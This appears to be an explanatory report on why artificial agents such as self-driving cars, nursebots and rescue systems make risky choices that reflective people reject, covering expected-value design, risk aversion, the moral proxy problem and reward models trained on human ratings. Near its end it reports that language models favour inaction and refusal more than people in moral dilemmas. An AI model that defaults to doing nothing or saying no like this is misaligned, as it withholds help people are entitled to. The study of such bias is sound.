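# When artificial agents choose against considered human judgement

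## What does it mean for a machine to choose against considered human judgement?

Machines now make choices that drivers, nurses, financial traders and teachers used to make, and some of those choices risk serious harm. A natural way to assess such a machine is to ask whether a thoughtful person would have done the same. Sometimes the person would have chosen differently, even with plenty of time to think. When that happens, the machine may be faulty, its designers may have given it a bad goal, or it may be following a rule that saves more lives in total than people would save by judging case by case.

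*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, by the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022), describes a self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway. Someone is stumbling at the side of the road ahead, and a car with two passengers is coming up behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the person at the roadside. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills the two passengers. A car built to minimise the expected number of deaths changes lanes. Thoma conjectures, without survey evidence, that many people would stay in the left lane, even with time to reflect, to rule out killing two people.

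Thoma's medical example is a nursebot, a robot that must decide whether a patient's symptom warrants an alarm. She gives no figures, but some invented ones show how the choice could go. Suppose the symptom signals a real emergency once in 500 times, and the designers count a missed emergency as 400 times as bad as a needless call to a human nurse. The robot then stays silent, because silence has the better expected outcome. A human nurse might accept both numbers and call for help anyway.

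Both machines are artificial agents, meaning systems that take in information and make decisions without continuous human input, and that nobody could sensibly hold morally responsible for the result. Designers give such a system an objective function, the measure of success that they build or train it to maximise. The function can be very simple, as in the nutritional assistant Thoma imagines, whose only goal is to get as many calories as possible into its user. A car needs a longer function that covers speed, fuel, the avoidance of accidents and the harm done in unavoidable ones, each weighted by how much it matters.

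A car can't know whether the person at the roadside will trip, so its designers have it maximise the expected value of the objective function. To find an expected value, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In the lane case each option has two outcomes, and the sums (counting deaths, so that lower is better) are:

- Staying in lane: (0.003 × 1) + (0.997 × 0) = 0.003 expected deaths
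- Changing lanes: (0.001 × 2) + (0.999 × 0) = 0.002 expected deaths

Changing lanes results in one fewer expected death per thousand such encounters. This calculation gives no extra weight to the possibility that two people die at once, which is the outcome the cautious driver wants to rule out.

### Considered judgement

For Thoma, considered human judgement remains the standard for calling a machine's choice good or bad, since people build these machines to serve human ends. The term comes from moral philosophy. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1951) proposed testing moral principles roughly as scientists test theories, using the verdicts of competent judges in place of observations. A competent judge is of normal intelligence, knows the facts of the case, keeps an open mind, tries to allow for personal bias and can imagine what is at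 stake for everyone involved. Competence does not depend on which moral principles the judge believes in, since the test would then be circular.

Rawls then set seven conditions on the judgement itself. The judge must be safe from the consequences of the verdict and stand to gain nothing by it. The case must be a real conflict of interests, preferably of a familiar sort. The judge must look carefully into the facts, give everyone concerned a fair hearing, and feel certain of the verdict. Other competent judges, at other times and places, must generally decide similar cases the same way. Finally, the judge must not have reached the verdict by consciously applying ethical principles.

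That last condition is needed because a judgement derived from a principle can't be used to test that principle. An engineer who decides that the car should change lanes by calculating the expected deaths in the lane case has only restated the rule.

Taken strictly, Rawls's 1951 conditions would exclude most of what people say about machines. They rule out all judgements on hypothetical cases, and the lane case is invented. His 1971 account was looser. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a considered judgement requires the ability, the opportunity and the desire to get the answer right, which means being reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and with nothing to win or lose. The later method also admits invented cases as arguments to weigh. Thoma seems to use something like this looser sense, and her main requirement is time to deliberate.

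Even the looser sense excludes many decisions. A driver who swerves half a second before a collision may react well, but has no time to form a considered judgement. Rawls called considered judgements "intuitive", but he distinguished this from "impulsive", because an intuitive judgement may follow a long inquiry. The designers of a self-driving car, unlike the driver, have time for such an inquiry before the car reaches the road.

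A majority preference isn't considered judgement either. Between 2016 and 2020 the Moral Machine, a website run by MIT, collected answers to crash dilemmas from people worldwide. In a shorter article for the London School of Economics, Thoma points out that people's moral judgements can be unreliable, particularly about situations they have never deliberated about in their own lives, and that the dilemmas left out uncertainty. Collecting more answers gives a better estimate of what people say when a website asks them, but it doesn't make the answers more considered. Rawls did want wide agreement, but among judges who had already met his other conditions.

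Behaviour is an even worse guide to considered judgement. Hurried drivers speed and tired nurses get used to alarms, and many of them would not defend this if asked the next day. A car that copied average driving perfectly would also copy the speeding.

### How principles and cases correct each other

Considered judgements can be mistaken, and Rawls did not treat them as final. In his method of reflective equilibrium, a person compares their judgements with the general principles that might explain them, and revises one or the other until they agree.

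Someone might believe that a driver should always minimise expected deaths, and also feel sure, after some thought, that the car should have stayed in its lane. These beliefs can't both be right, so they could give up the verdict on the lane case, or weaken the principle so that a driver may give extra weight to avoiding the worst outcome. In what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls narrow reflective equilibrium, they would look for principles that fit the judgements they started with, and change those judgements only slightly. Rawls preferred the wide version, in which they must also consider rival principles and the arguments for and against each, and might have to give up any of their starting beliefs. They would have to consider, for example, the argument that a manufacturer makes this choice for thousands of cars at once.

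A person's rejection of a machine's choice is provisional. It may disappear once they understand the designers' reasons, but if it survives, it counts as evidence against the designers' principle. So neither people's dislike of the choice nor better numbers can settle the disagreement on its own.

Critics doubt that reflection is as reliable as this requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and wording of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgements, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Defenders of the method reply that people who know about such effects can allow for them, which seems a bit optimistic given the finding. At the least, if people reject a machine's choice but stop rejecting it when the same case is reworded, their rejection is weak evidence that the machine chose badly.

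### Three kinds of divergence

In this report, a divergence is a machine's choice that people would reject in a considered judgement about that case. The nursebot's silence could be a divergence for quite different reasons.

The robot failed to raise an alarm in a situation where its designers wanted one, perhaps because a sensor misread the patient's pulse. This is a malfunction, as is any case in which a system fails to do what its designers wanted. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a driverless car in Austin, Texas, stopped briefly for a school bus and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The operator, Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo, treated the behaviour as a defect and in December 2025 announced a software recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles. Waymo wanted its cars to stop, whether the fault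 lay in what they detected or in how engineers had written the rules.

Or perhaps the sensors worked, but the designers had set the penalty for a needless call far too high because they were thinking about staffing bills. The robot then maximised its objective function as they intended, but the function itself was wrong, a problem called misspecification. The calorie-maximising assistant would be another example if anyone deployed it, since it would keep recommending food to someone who had eaten more than enough. Designers who saw that happen would want to change the goal.

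The robot may also stay silent beside a patient who needs help even when its sensors work and its designers, having thought hard about the weights, would choose them again. The designers know this will happen occasionally. They accept it because fewer needless calls leave nurses free for other emergencies, and over many thousands of patients more people survive. A nurse who considers this one patient, with the same information and no time pressure, still thinks the robot should call. This is an endorsed divergence, because the designers stand by the choice as part of a policy, while a reflective person facing the single case would not make it. Thoma expects machines to make some choices "at odds with even considered human judgement" if designers take the standpoint of those who control many machines at once. The question of whose standpoint to take is part of what she calls the moral proxy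 problem.

Malfunctions and misspecified goals can do at least as much damage, and they can be hard to fix. The Straits Times reports that most of the school-bus incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating its cars, and that the US road-safety regulator opened a query into 2,895 of the cars to find out whether the fix was adequate. (Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.) But nobody has to defend a malfunction as the right choice. Once the designers recognise the error, they and their critics agree that it should be fixed, and they still have to work out how to fix it and who should compensate for the harm.

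Endorsed divergence is the lasting moral problem of the three because better engineering won't remove it. Improved sensors would give the car in the lane case more accurate probabilities, but as long as any uncertainty remained, the option with fewer expected deaths would sometimes be one that a cautious person rejects. When minimising expected deaths conflicts with choosing as that person would, "We can't do both", as Thoma puts it. Either the designers accept a worse total, or the public accepts individual choices that it would not have made.

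### Placing a real case

It takes a lot of evidence to show that a real event was an endorsed divergence. The system must have worked as its designers intended. The designers must have understood what their rule would do in such cases, be willing to stand by it, and have decent evidence that the totals are better. People judging the single case must reject the choice under good conditions, using only the information the machine had at the time, because once someone has died, a risk of one in a thousand looks reckless to almost anyone.

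The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 did what its engineers had set it up to do, so it did not choose against considered human judgement. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber's engineers had installed a feature that held back any planned braking for a full second, so that the car would not make extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. Connecticut Public (2018) reported from the preliminary findings that Uber's system also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had fitted at the factory, to reduce the potential for "erratic vehicle behavior". Uber made both choices deliberately, for reasons that covered many encounters.

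The difficulty is with the designers' side of the case. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. A company that hasn't properly assessed the risks can't credibly claim that its policy does better in total. The policy also relied on the operator to catch whatever the car missed, and accounts differ on whether the system alerted her. According to the preliminary findings, it gave no alert, while IEEE Spectrum describes an alert as the car handed back control. On this evidence, the crash looks more like the result of misspecification than of a hard choice that the designers had thought through.

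### Whose judgement?

Placing a case also depends on what the people on the other side think, and they may disagree with each other. Rawls dealt with such disagreement through his definition of a considered judgement. If a third of competent judges decide one way, a third decide the opposite way and the rest don't know, none of their verdicts is a considered judgement. By that standard, a machine could not go against considered judgement in a contested case, because there would be none. The later method allows two careful people to reach different equilibria, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one response is to accept that both views may be equally justified.

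Attitudes to risk are probably a case of this kind. Thoma argues that staying in lane is neither irrational nor immoral, and that people can reasonably disagree about how cautious to be. She doesn't argue that a human driver who changed lanes would be doing wrong. So some reflective people would make the same choice as the car in her example and others would not, and whether the car has chosen "against human judgement" depends on whom one asks. A cautious owner may well find the choice reckless, but that doesn't establish the stronger charge that it falls outside the whole range of what careful people could accept.

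The range also creates a problem for designers. A reader who commented on Thoma's article asked whether using a person as the model might give no answer about how to program the machine when either choice would be rational for that person.

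## Why would a well-designed machine make a choice that a reflective person rejects?

In practice, designers build a machine to maximise the expected value of its objective function without asking how cautious it should be. This design fixes the machine's level of caution, whatever the people around it think about risk. Thoma argues that designing machines this way is a substantial commitment, and that designers and philosophers seldom acknowledge it.

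The standard textbook definition, from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, is that a rational agent selects the action it expects to maximise its performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. A machine that fits this definition is risk neutral, which means it ranks options by expected value alone, however widely their outcomes vary. A risk-averse person, by contrast, will accept a lower expected value to reduce the chance of a bad outcome.

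### Why diminishing returns don't make a machine cautious

Suppose someone can have £100 for certain or a 50% chance of £300. The gamble is worth £150 on average, but many people would take the £100. Economists often explain this by diminishing marginal utility, which means that each extra pound is worth a little less to a person than the one before. In a seminar talk, Thoma worked through the example using the square root of the money as its utility. The certain £100 has a utility of 10. The £300 has a utility of about 17.3, so a 50% chance of it has an expected utility of about 8.66, and a person who maximises expected utility takes the £100.

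Designers can build the same sum into a machine, but it only accounts for caution about goods that matter less the more of them one has. Lara Buchak's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares two coffee drinkers. One loves coffee but can't tolerate more than one cup. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first, but is very reluctant to give up a guaranteed cup for a gamble. Both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two. Thoma calls the second drinker's attitude pure risk aversion, because it concerns the gamble and would remain even if every cup were equally good.

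Even with money, diminishing utility does not fully explain people's aversion to risk. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse a coin toss between losing $100 and winning $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse one between losing $1,000 and winning any sum, however large. Many people would refuse the small bet but risk $1,000 for an even chance of a million.

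The designers of a rescue system would normally count every life equally, so the third person saved adds as much to the objective function as the first. Diminishing returns therefore can't explain caution about risks to lives. Designers could build in diminishing returns for other goods. A car's objective function, for example, might give less credit for the tenth minute saved on a journey than for the first, and the car would then take fewer risks with journey times. But this only changes the score that the function gives to each outcome. The machine still maximises the expected score, so it remains risk-neutral about the score itself.

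Some economists would call this a disagreement about words. They use "utility" for any numbers that represent a person's consistent preferences, so they can assign a cautious rescuer a utility that rises less with each additional person saved, even if the rescuer values every life equally. Thoma accepts this use of the word, but argues that designers following the standard approach use it differently. They first specify what counts as success, and how much, and then have the machine maximise the expected amount of it.

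### One life for certain

Thoma's clearest case is an automated rescue coordination centre that has one team and must choose between two fatal accidents. If the team goes to Accident 1, it will certainly save one person. If it goes to Accident 2, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. All the lives are equally valuable, and the options don't differ in any other morally important way.

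A risk-neutral centre sends the team to Accident 2, where it saves 1.5 people on average, rather than to Accident 1, where it would save one person for certain. Thoma thinks that many human coordinators, with time to deliberate, would choose Accident 1. For readers who disagree, she lowers the chance of saving three people at Accident 2 to 34%. The average is then 1.02, so the neutral centre still chooses Accident 2 for an expected gain of one-fiftieth of a life, even though it will save nobody about two times in three. She finds it very hard to see what a coordinator would be doing wrong, morally or rationally, by choosing Accident 1.

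There is good evidence that people are cautious in general. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reviews experiments in which people chose between lotteries. In a 2002 study by Holt and Laury, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk averse, depending on the condition, and at most 29% were risk neutral. Another researcher offered farmers in India lotteries with prizes that sometimes exceeded a month's income. Nearly all of the farmers were somewhat risk averse, and they became more so as the prizes grew. However, the people in these experiments were choosing for themselves and about money, which is quite different from choosing whom to rescue.

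An experiment by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman is a closer match. Participants chose between two programmes to fight an epidemic expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. With those numbers divided by 200, the choice is almost exactly Thoma's 34% case. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that 72% of participants preferred the certain rescue. But when the experimenters described the same programmes by how many people would die, 78% preferred the gamble.

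Thoma's case can be reworded in the same way. If the team goes to Accident 1, three people will certainly die, and if it goes to Accident 2, there is a 34% chance that only one will. Someone who reads this version might well send the team to Accident 2. So the experiment supports her prediction about the case as she words it, but it also suggests that some people's preference for the certain rescue depends on the wording, which a considered judgement should not.

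### How much caution does each case need?

The lane case looks like the same kind of choice, with deaths in place of rescues. Staying in lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing one person, while changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of killing two. In her talk, Thoma noted that a person who compared only the worst outcomes would stay, because one death is better than two. That rule is extreme, since it would require staying even if the chance of hitting the person at the roadside were 90%. Thoma added that nobody needs to go that far, and that it might be enough to give the worst possible outcomes greater weight.

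It is possible to check how much greater. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, treats a gamble as a guaranteed minimum plus a chance of something better. For a gamble with two possible outcomes, her formula is:

Value of the gamble = worst value + r(p) × (best value − worst value)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and r is the person's risk function, which sets how much weight p gets. An impossible gain must get no weight and a certain gain full weight, so r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and a higher probability must never get less weight than a lower one. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. In Buchak's usual example of a cautious person, r(p) = p², so a 50% chance of a gain gets a weight of only 0.25.

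For this person, going to Accident 2 is worth 0 + (0.25 × 3) = 0.75, against 1 for the certain rescue. With a 34% chance of success, it is worth only about 0.35. So a fairly ordinary degree of caution leads to the choice that Thoma expects.

The same person changes lanes. Counting each death as −1, the values are:

- Staying in lane: −1 + (0.997² × 1) = −0.006
- Changing lanes: −2 + (0.999² × 2) = −0.004

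Squaring roughly doubles the weight of every small chance of death. It does so for both options, so staying in lane still comes out about one and a half times as bad as changing. A higher power of p increases the caution, but it takes a very high power to reverse the result. If r(p) is p to the power k, the more cautious option wins only when k exceeds these values:

| Choice | k must exceed |
|---|---|
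| Save one for certain, or take a 34% chance of saving three | about 1.02 |
| Save one for certain, or take a 50% chance of saving three | about 1.6 |
| Stay in lane, or change lanes | about 482 |

Someone with a k of 482 would rather save one person for certain than take a 99% chance of saving 120. Buchak distinguishes risk attitudes that are coherent from those that are also reasonable. Her example is a person who always stays at home because driving might lead to an accident, and so misses many good things. That person's preferences are consistent, but most of us would say that they give the worst case too much importance, and the same is surely true of someone with a k of 482.

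But some risk functions that aren't powers of p behave differently. One is r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p), which also meets Buchak's conditions. A person with this function would choose the certain rescue over the 50% gamble, by 1 to 0.88, and would stay in lane, by −0.055 to −0.063. They aren't absurdly timid about rescues either, since they would take a 99% chance of saving two people over saving one for certain. However, they give a one-in-a-million chance of disaster the weight that a neutral person gives to one in a thousand, which might well keep them off the road.

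On Buchak's theory, the lane judgement requires giving a 0.3% chance of the bad outcome less than twice the weight of a 0.1% chance, so the worst thousandth of the possibilities has to count for more than the next two thousandths together. Some people may think like this. Kahneman and Tversky found that people will pay more to cut a chance of harm from 10% to zero than from 20% to 10%, and staying in lane cuts the chance of a second death to zero. But this is a special concern with eliminating rare disasters, and the general caution that explains the rescue case doesn't explain it.

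The driver who stays in lane may think that two deaths in one crash are worse than two deaths in separate crashes. To justify staying, though, two deaths together would have to be more than three times as bad as a single death, and the driver would then have to prefer three people dying in three separate crashes to two dying in one. This view isn't pure risk aversion, because it concerns how bad the outcomes are. If designers agreed with it, they could write it into the objective function, and a perfectly risk-neutral car would stay in its lane.

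The driver may instead object to the swerve. The person at the roadside is already in danger from the car, whereas changing lanes endangers two people who would otherwise have been safe. Thoma asks readers to suppose that all other morally relevant factors are equal, but they may not manage to. One could test this by swapping the risks, so that staying in lane had the 0.1% chance of killing two people and changing lanes had the 0.3% chance of killing one. Someone who wanted to avoid a double death would now change lanes, while someone who disliked swerving would stay in lane.

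The rescue case is therefore the better example of a conflict over risk, though the claim that people would reject the neutral car's choice still stands. Designers who heard complaints about the lane case would need to find out what people were objecting to before changing anything.

### Is it irrational to be risk averse?

A designer could reply that cautious people are making a mistake that a machine shouldn't copy. Many decision theorists think that rational people maximise expected utility, and they support this with axioms, general conditions that any rational set of preferences is supposed to meet. Under the most disputed axiom, the sure-thing principle, circumstances in which two options have the same result shouldn't affect the choice between them.

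In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described preferences that break this principle. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. These preferences conflict, as becomes clear if each option is treated as a lottery with 100 tickets. In each pair, 89 tickets pay the same under both options. On the other 11, one option pays $1 million on every ticket, and the other pays $5 million on ten tickets and nothing on the last. A person who follows the sure-thing principle must therefore take the safer option both times or the riskier option both times.

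The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Buchak's 2013 book, *Risk and Rationality*, lists three responses to the conflict between expected utility theory and popular preferences. One can give up the theory, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the outcomes, for instance by counting "nothing, after passing up a certain million" as worse than plain nothing. Buchak gives up the theory. Her critics answer that people who break its axioms will plan one thing and later do another, and will sometimes refuse free information. Philosophers discuss the first objection, inconsistency over time, the most, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

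These are serious objections to Buchak's formula, but they don't show that a rescue coordinator must be neutral about lives. A coordinator could meet every axiom and still choose Accident 1 by assigning less additional utility to the third life than to the first. To rule this out, the designer needs a premise that the axioms don't supply, that utility must equal the real value of the outcome, with every life counting the same.

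A more direct argument starts from the people in danger. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) objects to Buchak's proposal that society should evaluate distributions with a risk-averse rule. When extended to uncertain prospects, the rule can recommend choices that go against the unanimous preferences of rational individuals. Thoma's rescue case can be adapted to create a similar conflict. Suppose that the four people who might be saved don't yet know which accident they will be in, and each is equally likely to be any of the four. If the team goes to Accident 1, each has a 25% chance of being the survivor. If it goes to Accident 2, each has a 37.5% chance of survival, or 25.5% in the harder version. Since each person either lives or dies, even a very cautious person should prefer the better chance. All four would want the team to go to Accident 2, so a coordinator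 who chose Accident 1 out of caution would overrule everyone the caution was meant to protect.

This argument seems harder to dismiss than the one from the axioms. But it assumes that a coordinator should choose as though the victims didn't know their places, and by the time of the call they do. The person at Accident 1 could object that the team is giving up a certain rescue for a gamble. Whether that objection outweighs the better odds for the group is a moral question that can't be settled by decision theory alone.

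Thoma answers the charge of irrationality as she does in the lane case, by arguing that people can reasonably disagree about how cautious to be. Some moral philosophers have gone further and required caution. Rawls did so for people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it, and defenders of precautionary principles do too. Thoma's case rests heavily on intuition, particularly about the 34% rescue, and a defender of expected value could reject that intuition. But she only needs to show that caution is permissible. If it is, a neutral machine that sends the team to Accident 2 is following one acceptable attitude to risk rather than correcting an error, and a human coordinator might have followed a different one.

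### On whose behalf does the machine choose?

If several attitudes are acceptable, a designer needs a reason to pick one. Thoma suggests asking whom the machine is acting for. She regards it as a moral proxy, which makes decisions on behalf of a human agent. The moral proxy problem is that often nobody has settled which human agent this is.

The machine might act for what she calls low-level agents, those who would have faced the individual choice without the machine, such as the owner of a self-driving car or the local authority that runs a rescue centre. Or it might act for high-level agents, who can control the choices of many machines at once, such as designers, distributors and regulators.

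A well-designed machine may make a choice that a reflective person rejects because its designers framed the decision differently. On a low-level framing, designers treat the machine's choice as the one the driver or coordinator would have faced, and they try to match that person's considered judgement, including their caution. On a high-level framing, they treat it as one of many similar choices they are settling together. Always taking the option with the higher expected value almost certainly gives the better total over enough independent repetitions. Thoma concludes that a machine designed on the high-level framing should be risk neutral, and that the standard design method tacitly adopts this framing.

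A well-designed machine can make a choice that a reflective person rejects because its designer and that person face different decisions, and each can choose reasonably. The coordinator considers one pair of accidents and saves the person who can be saved for certain. The designer considers every pair the system will ever meet and has it send the team to Accident 2. In an abstract for an earlier version of the paper, Thoma described the conflict as one within a single person: people tend to have inconsistent attitudes to small and large gambles, and expected utility theory rules out the inconsistency without identifying which attitude to change. In the published chapter, the two attitudes belong to different agents, so neither agent can be accused of inconsistency.

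The framing matters in Thoma's cases because what happens at one pair of accidents has no effect on the chances at any other. A neutral policy therefore doesn't improve the options in a particular case. It only changes which option the machine takes, and a cautious person has no reason to welcome that. Sometimes the framing doesn't matter, because a rule from above gives everyone what they want. For example, each car owner might choose a selfish setting if left alone and yet prefer every car to have an altruistic one, so they could all welcome a regulator who imposed it.

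Both framings have merit. Thoma cites liberal neutrality in support of the low-level one. This is the idea that governments and companies shouldn't impose one view where reasonable people disagree. They can avoid doing so by leaving the decision to individuals, for instance through adjustable settings. She finds the complaint that a fixed setting is paternalistic less convincing, because it assumes that the choice belonged to the user, which is the point in dispute.

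A low-level proxy also has to act for people whose attitude to risk the designers don't know. Buchak's rule is to take the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. If an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and heat will either bring relief or cause intense pain, she thinks one should apply ice, which is less likely to help much but can't do serious harm. The rule is plausible when the proxy acts for the person who bears the risk. In the lane case, however, the owner of the car is safe, and the risk falls on the person at the roadside and the two passengers behind. They have opposed interests in what the car does, so it isn't clear that the owner's caution should decide the matter.

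It is also not obvious that acting for people means sharing their caution. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a financial adviser who stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a wild bet and happens to win. If the client's caution was only a strategy for ending up with money, they have lost nothing they valued, but they have lost something if they also mind having their savings gambled. A low-level framing therefore supports a cautious machine more strongly if people care about the risks taken in their name as well as the results.

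The main argument for the high-level framing is that it describes the designers' situation correctly. Their one decision fixes thousands of others, and to build a cautious machine they would have to ignore the extra deaths they expect it to cause. Another argument concerns luck. Two people may own identical cars, but only one of the cars ever meets a stumbling pedestrian. The philosophers Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think it unfair to blame the unlucky owner alone, and they would hold all the users responsible together. Thoma adds that holding the manufacturer responsible would avoid the unfairness equally well, and it would then be natural to frame the choice from the manufacturer's standpoint.

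### Why a designer can't use both

Many writers on AI would decline to choose a single party as the one for whom a machine is a proxy. The philosophers Taddeo and Floridi, whom Thoma quotes, attribute the effects of AI to countless interactions among designers, developers, users, software and hardware, and they hold that responsibility is distributed in the same way. On this view, a self-driving car could be a proxy for both its owner and its manufacturer.

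Thoma objects that somebody has to specify a decision before anybody can make it. Suppose that the manufacturer and its customers negotiate. They could be discussing what one car should do in one encounter, or what all the cars should do in every such encounter, and the reasonable answer differs between the two. They have to agree on which question they are discussing before they can bargain over the answer. They might choose different framings for different technologies, such as cars and nursebots, but they need one framing for each.

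It is also hard to share the blame fairly afterwards. If customers insist on cautious cars and more people die overall, it seems unfair to hold the designers responsible for the total number of deaths. It also seems unfair to hold an owner responsible when the designers insist on neutral cars, because the car's choice then only makes sense as part of a policy for the whole fleet.

The two sides could compromise on the degree of caution, but in Thoma's cases that might achieve little, because each case has only two options and a compromise setting still gives one side everything it wanted and the other nothing. Suppose they agree on Buchak's r(p) = p², which is more cautious than neutral but less cautious than some of the customers would like. In the lane case the car still changes lanes, as a neutral car would, so the cautious customers gain nothing. A rescue centre with the same setting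 goes to Accident 1 every time, and over the years it almost certainly saves fewer people than a neutral one.

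## Why do systems trained on human judgements still depart from them?

Designers could let a machine learn from people how cautious to be, rather than decide this themselves. They could show people pairs of choices, ask which is better, and train the machine to choose what people prefer. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do part of their training this way and call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback.

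Training on human ratings spares designers from writing an objective function by hand, because software infers one from the ratings. But that function describes what people chose when asked, which they might not endorse on reflection. Divergences that arise this way usually come from misspecified goals. They can be harder to spot than a badly chosen penalty because no designer wrote the goal down.

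### From ratings to behaviour

The training has three steps:

1. Raters look at pairs of outputs, such as two replies to a question or two ways for a car to crash, and say which is better.
2. Engineers fit a reward model, a program that gives each output a score, so that the scores predict the raters' choices.
3. Engineers train the system to produce outputs with high scores.

The second step usually relies on a formula called the Bradley-Terry model:

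Probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores predict that raters will split evenly. If 60% of raters prefer A, the formula gives A a score about 0.4 higher, and if 90% do, about 2.2 higher.

Quick judgements enter the training data when it is collected. A rater chooses between two possible crashes, and the dataset records only the choice, not how long the rater thought or whether they would say the same tomorrow, so a snap reaction counts as much as a careful verdict. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that AI systems should mirror human reasoning, point out that asking only for choices is easier on participants and lets researchers collect far more data. They also note that people in such studies often don't know at first how they want to decide, and that the model that best fits their choices can change over time.

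Random errors do little harm because they tend to cancel out as ratings accumulate, but a bias that raters share remains. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A because of the question's wording, though all of them would prefer B if they thought about it. A system that always picks the higher-scoring option raises this 60% error rate to 100%, because it chooses A every time, just as it would if 99% of raters had preferred A.

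Fitting a model to people's ratings can introduce errors even when every rating is careful. Many researchers assume that people judge a case by adding up its weighted features, but many people Keswani and colleagues interviewed for an earlier study described rules with thresholds. For example, a nurse might always call for help if a patient's oxygen level falls below 90%. A weighted sum fitted to her past decisions might let a healthy pulse and temperature make up for low oxygen. It would then agree with her about most patients but not call for help when a patient's only symptom is low oxygen.

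The reward model also estimates scores for outputs that nobody rated. Some estimates will be too high, and a system that searches for high scores will tend to find the overrated outputs. Developers of language models often penalise a system for moving too far from its starting behaviour, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

### A car trained by two raters

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) at Stony Brook University tried the method on crash dilemmas. *The Ethical Decision Head* describes the component they built, which is meant to take over a self-driving car when braking can't prevent a collision. It can stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They wrote 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. The component received each scenario as 40 numbers describing details such as the car's speed, its passengers and the pedestrians in each direction.

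The researchers set the right answers according to two ethical theories. Under the utilitarian rule, the car should hit as few pedestrians as possible, which meant swerving left in 100 scenarios, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40. Under the rule they called Kantian, the car should always stay on course, because swerving into someone uses that person as a means. Many Kantians would dispute this. A system can learn the Kantian answer without using any information about the scenario, so the researchers used that half of the experiment to check that their software worked, which it did.

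The human feedback came from two people, recruited from a college population, who had never studied either theory. They picked the more ethically appropriate trajectory from each pair they were shown. The reward model fitted to their choices had a weight of 0.7 in the training signal, and a fixed set of safety rules had the other 0.3. After two million training steps, the car that was supposed to be utilitarian followed the utilitarian rule in only 17 of 40 test scenarios (42.5%). It never swerved left, although swerving left every time would have been correct in half of the 200 scenarios. When the researchers removed the human feedback and trained on the fixed reward alone, accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

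Mbrice and colleagues report that in about half of the scenarios the car gave up strict casualty minimisation "in favor of self-sacrifice". They believe the car learned ethics as people practise it, faithfully picking up the raters' tendency to reward heroism and their dislike of redirecting harm onto someone new.

The results don't fit this reading very well. The utilitarian answers depend only on how many pedestrians the car hits, so whenever the car departed from them, it hit more pedestrians than it had to. That doesn't seem to amount to sacrificing its own passengers. The paper also mentions omission bias, the tendency to judge harm that one causes more harshly than equal harm that one allows. This could explain a car that stays on course too often, but this car did swerve right and never swerved left.

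A poor reward model would explain the result at least as well. The paper acknowledges that two raters are a very narrow basis for a reward model. During training, the learned score levelled off while performance by the utilitarian standard kept falling. One caption attributes this to overfitting, meaning that the reward model had learned noise in the ratings, but the discussion denies that the behaviour was a model failure. Comparing the raters' own choices with the car's, scenario by scenario, would help to show whether the reward model was at fault.

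The two accuracy figures aren't quite comparable either, since 90.3% is the peak of a training curve and can't be a score out of 40 questions. Still, the difference is large, and the experiment suggests that human feedback can lead a system far from the rule its designers meant to teach.

The paper gives much less support to a claim about human ethics, or about cars. The researchers matched their 40 numbers to a driving simulator called CARLA, but they ran no cars in it, and the paper's pictures of CARLA are only illustrations. A score of 42.5% also doesn't count as a departure from considered judgement, because the raters were not told to minimise casualties. If they had thought hard and still preferred some other outcome, the car with the worse score might have been the one that followed their considered judgement.

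### Language models that prefer to do nothing

Better evidence of omission bias comes from language models, because researchers have put the same dilemmas to models and to large groups of people. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies. The first compared 285 people, from a representative US sample, with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a chatbot version of Llama 3.1. In 13 of the 22 dilemmas, the better overall outcome conflicted with a moral rule, for example over assisted suicide or whistleblowing. In the other nine, self-interest conflicted with the common good.

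In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a rule. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option in the common-good dilemmas about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but an average of 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were.

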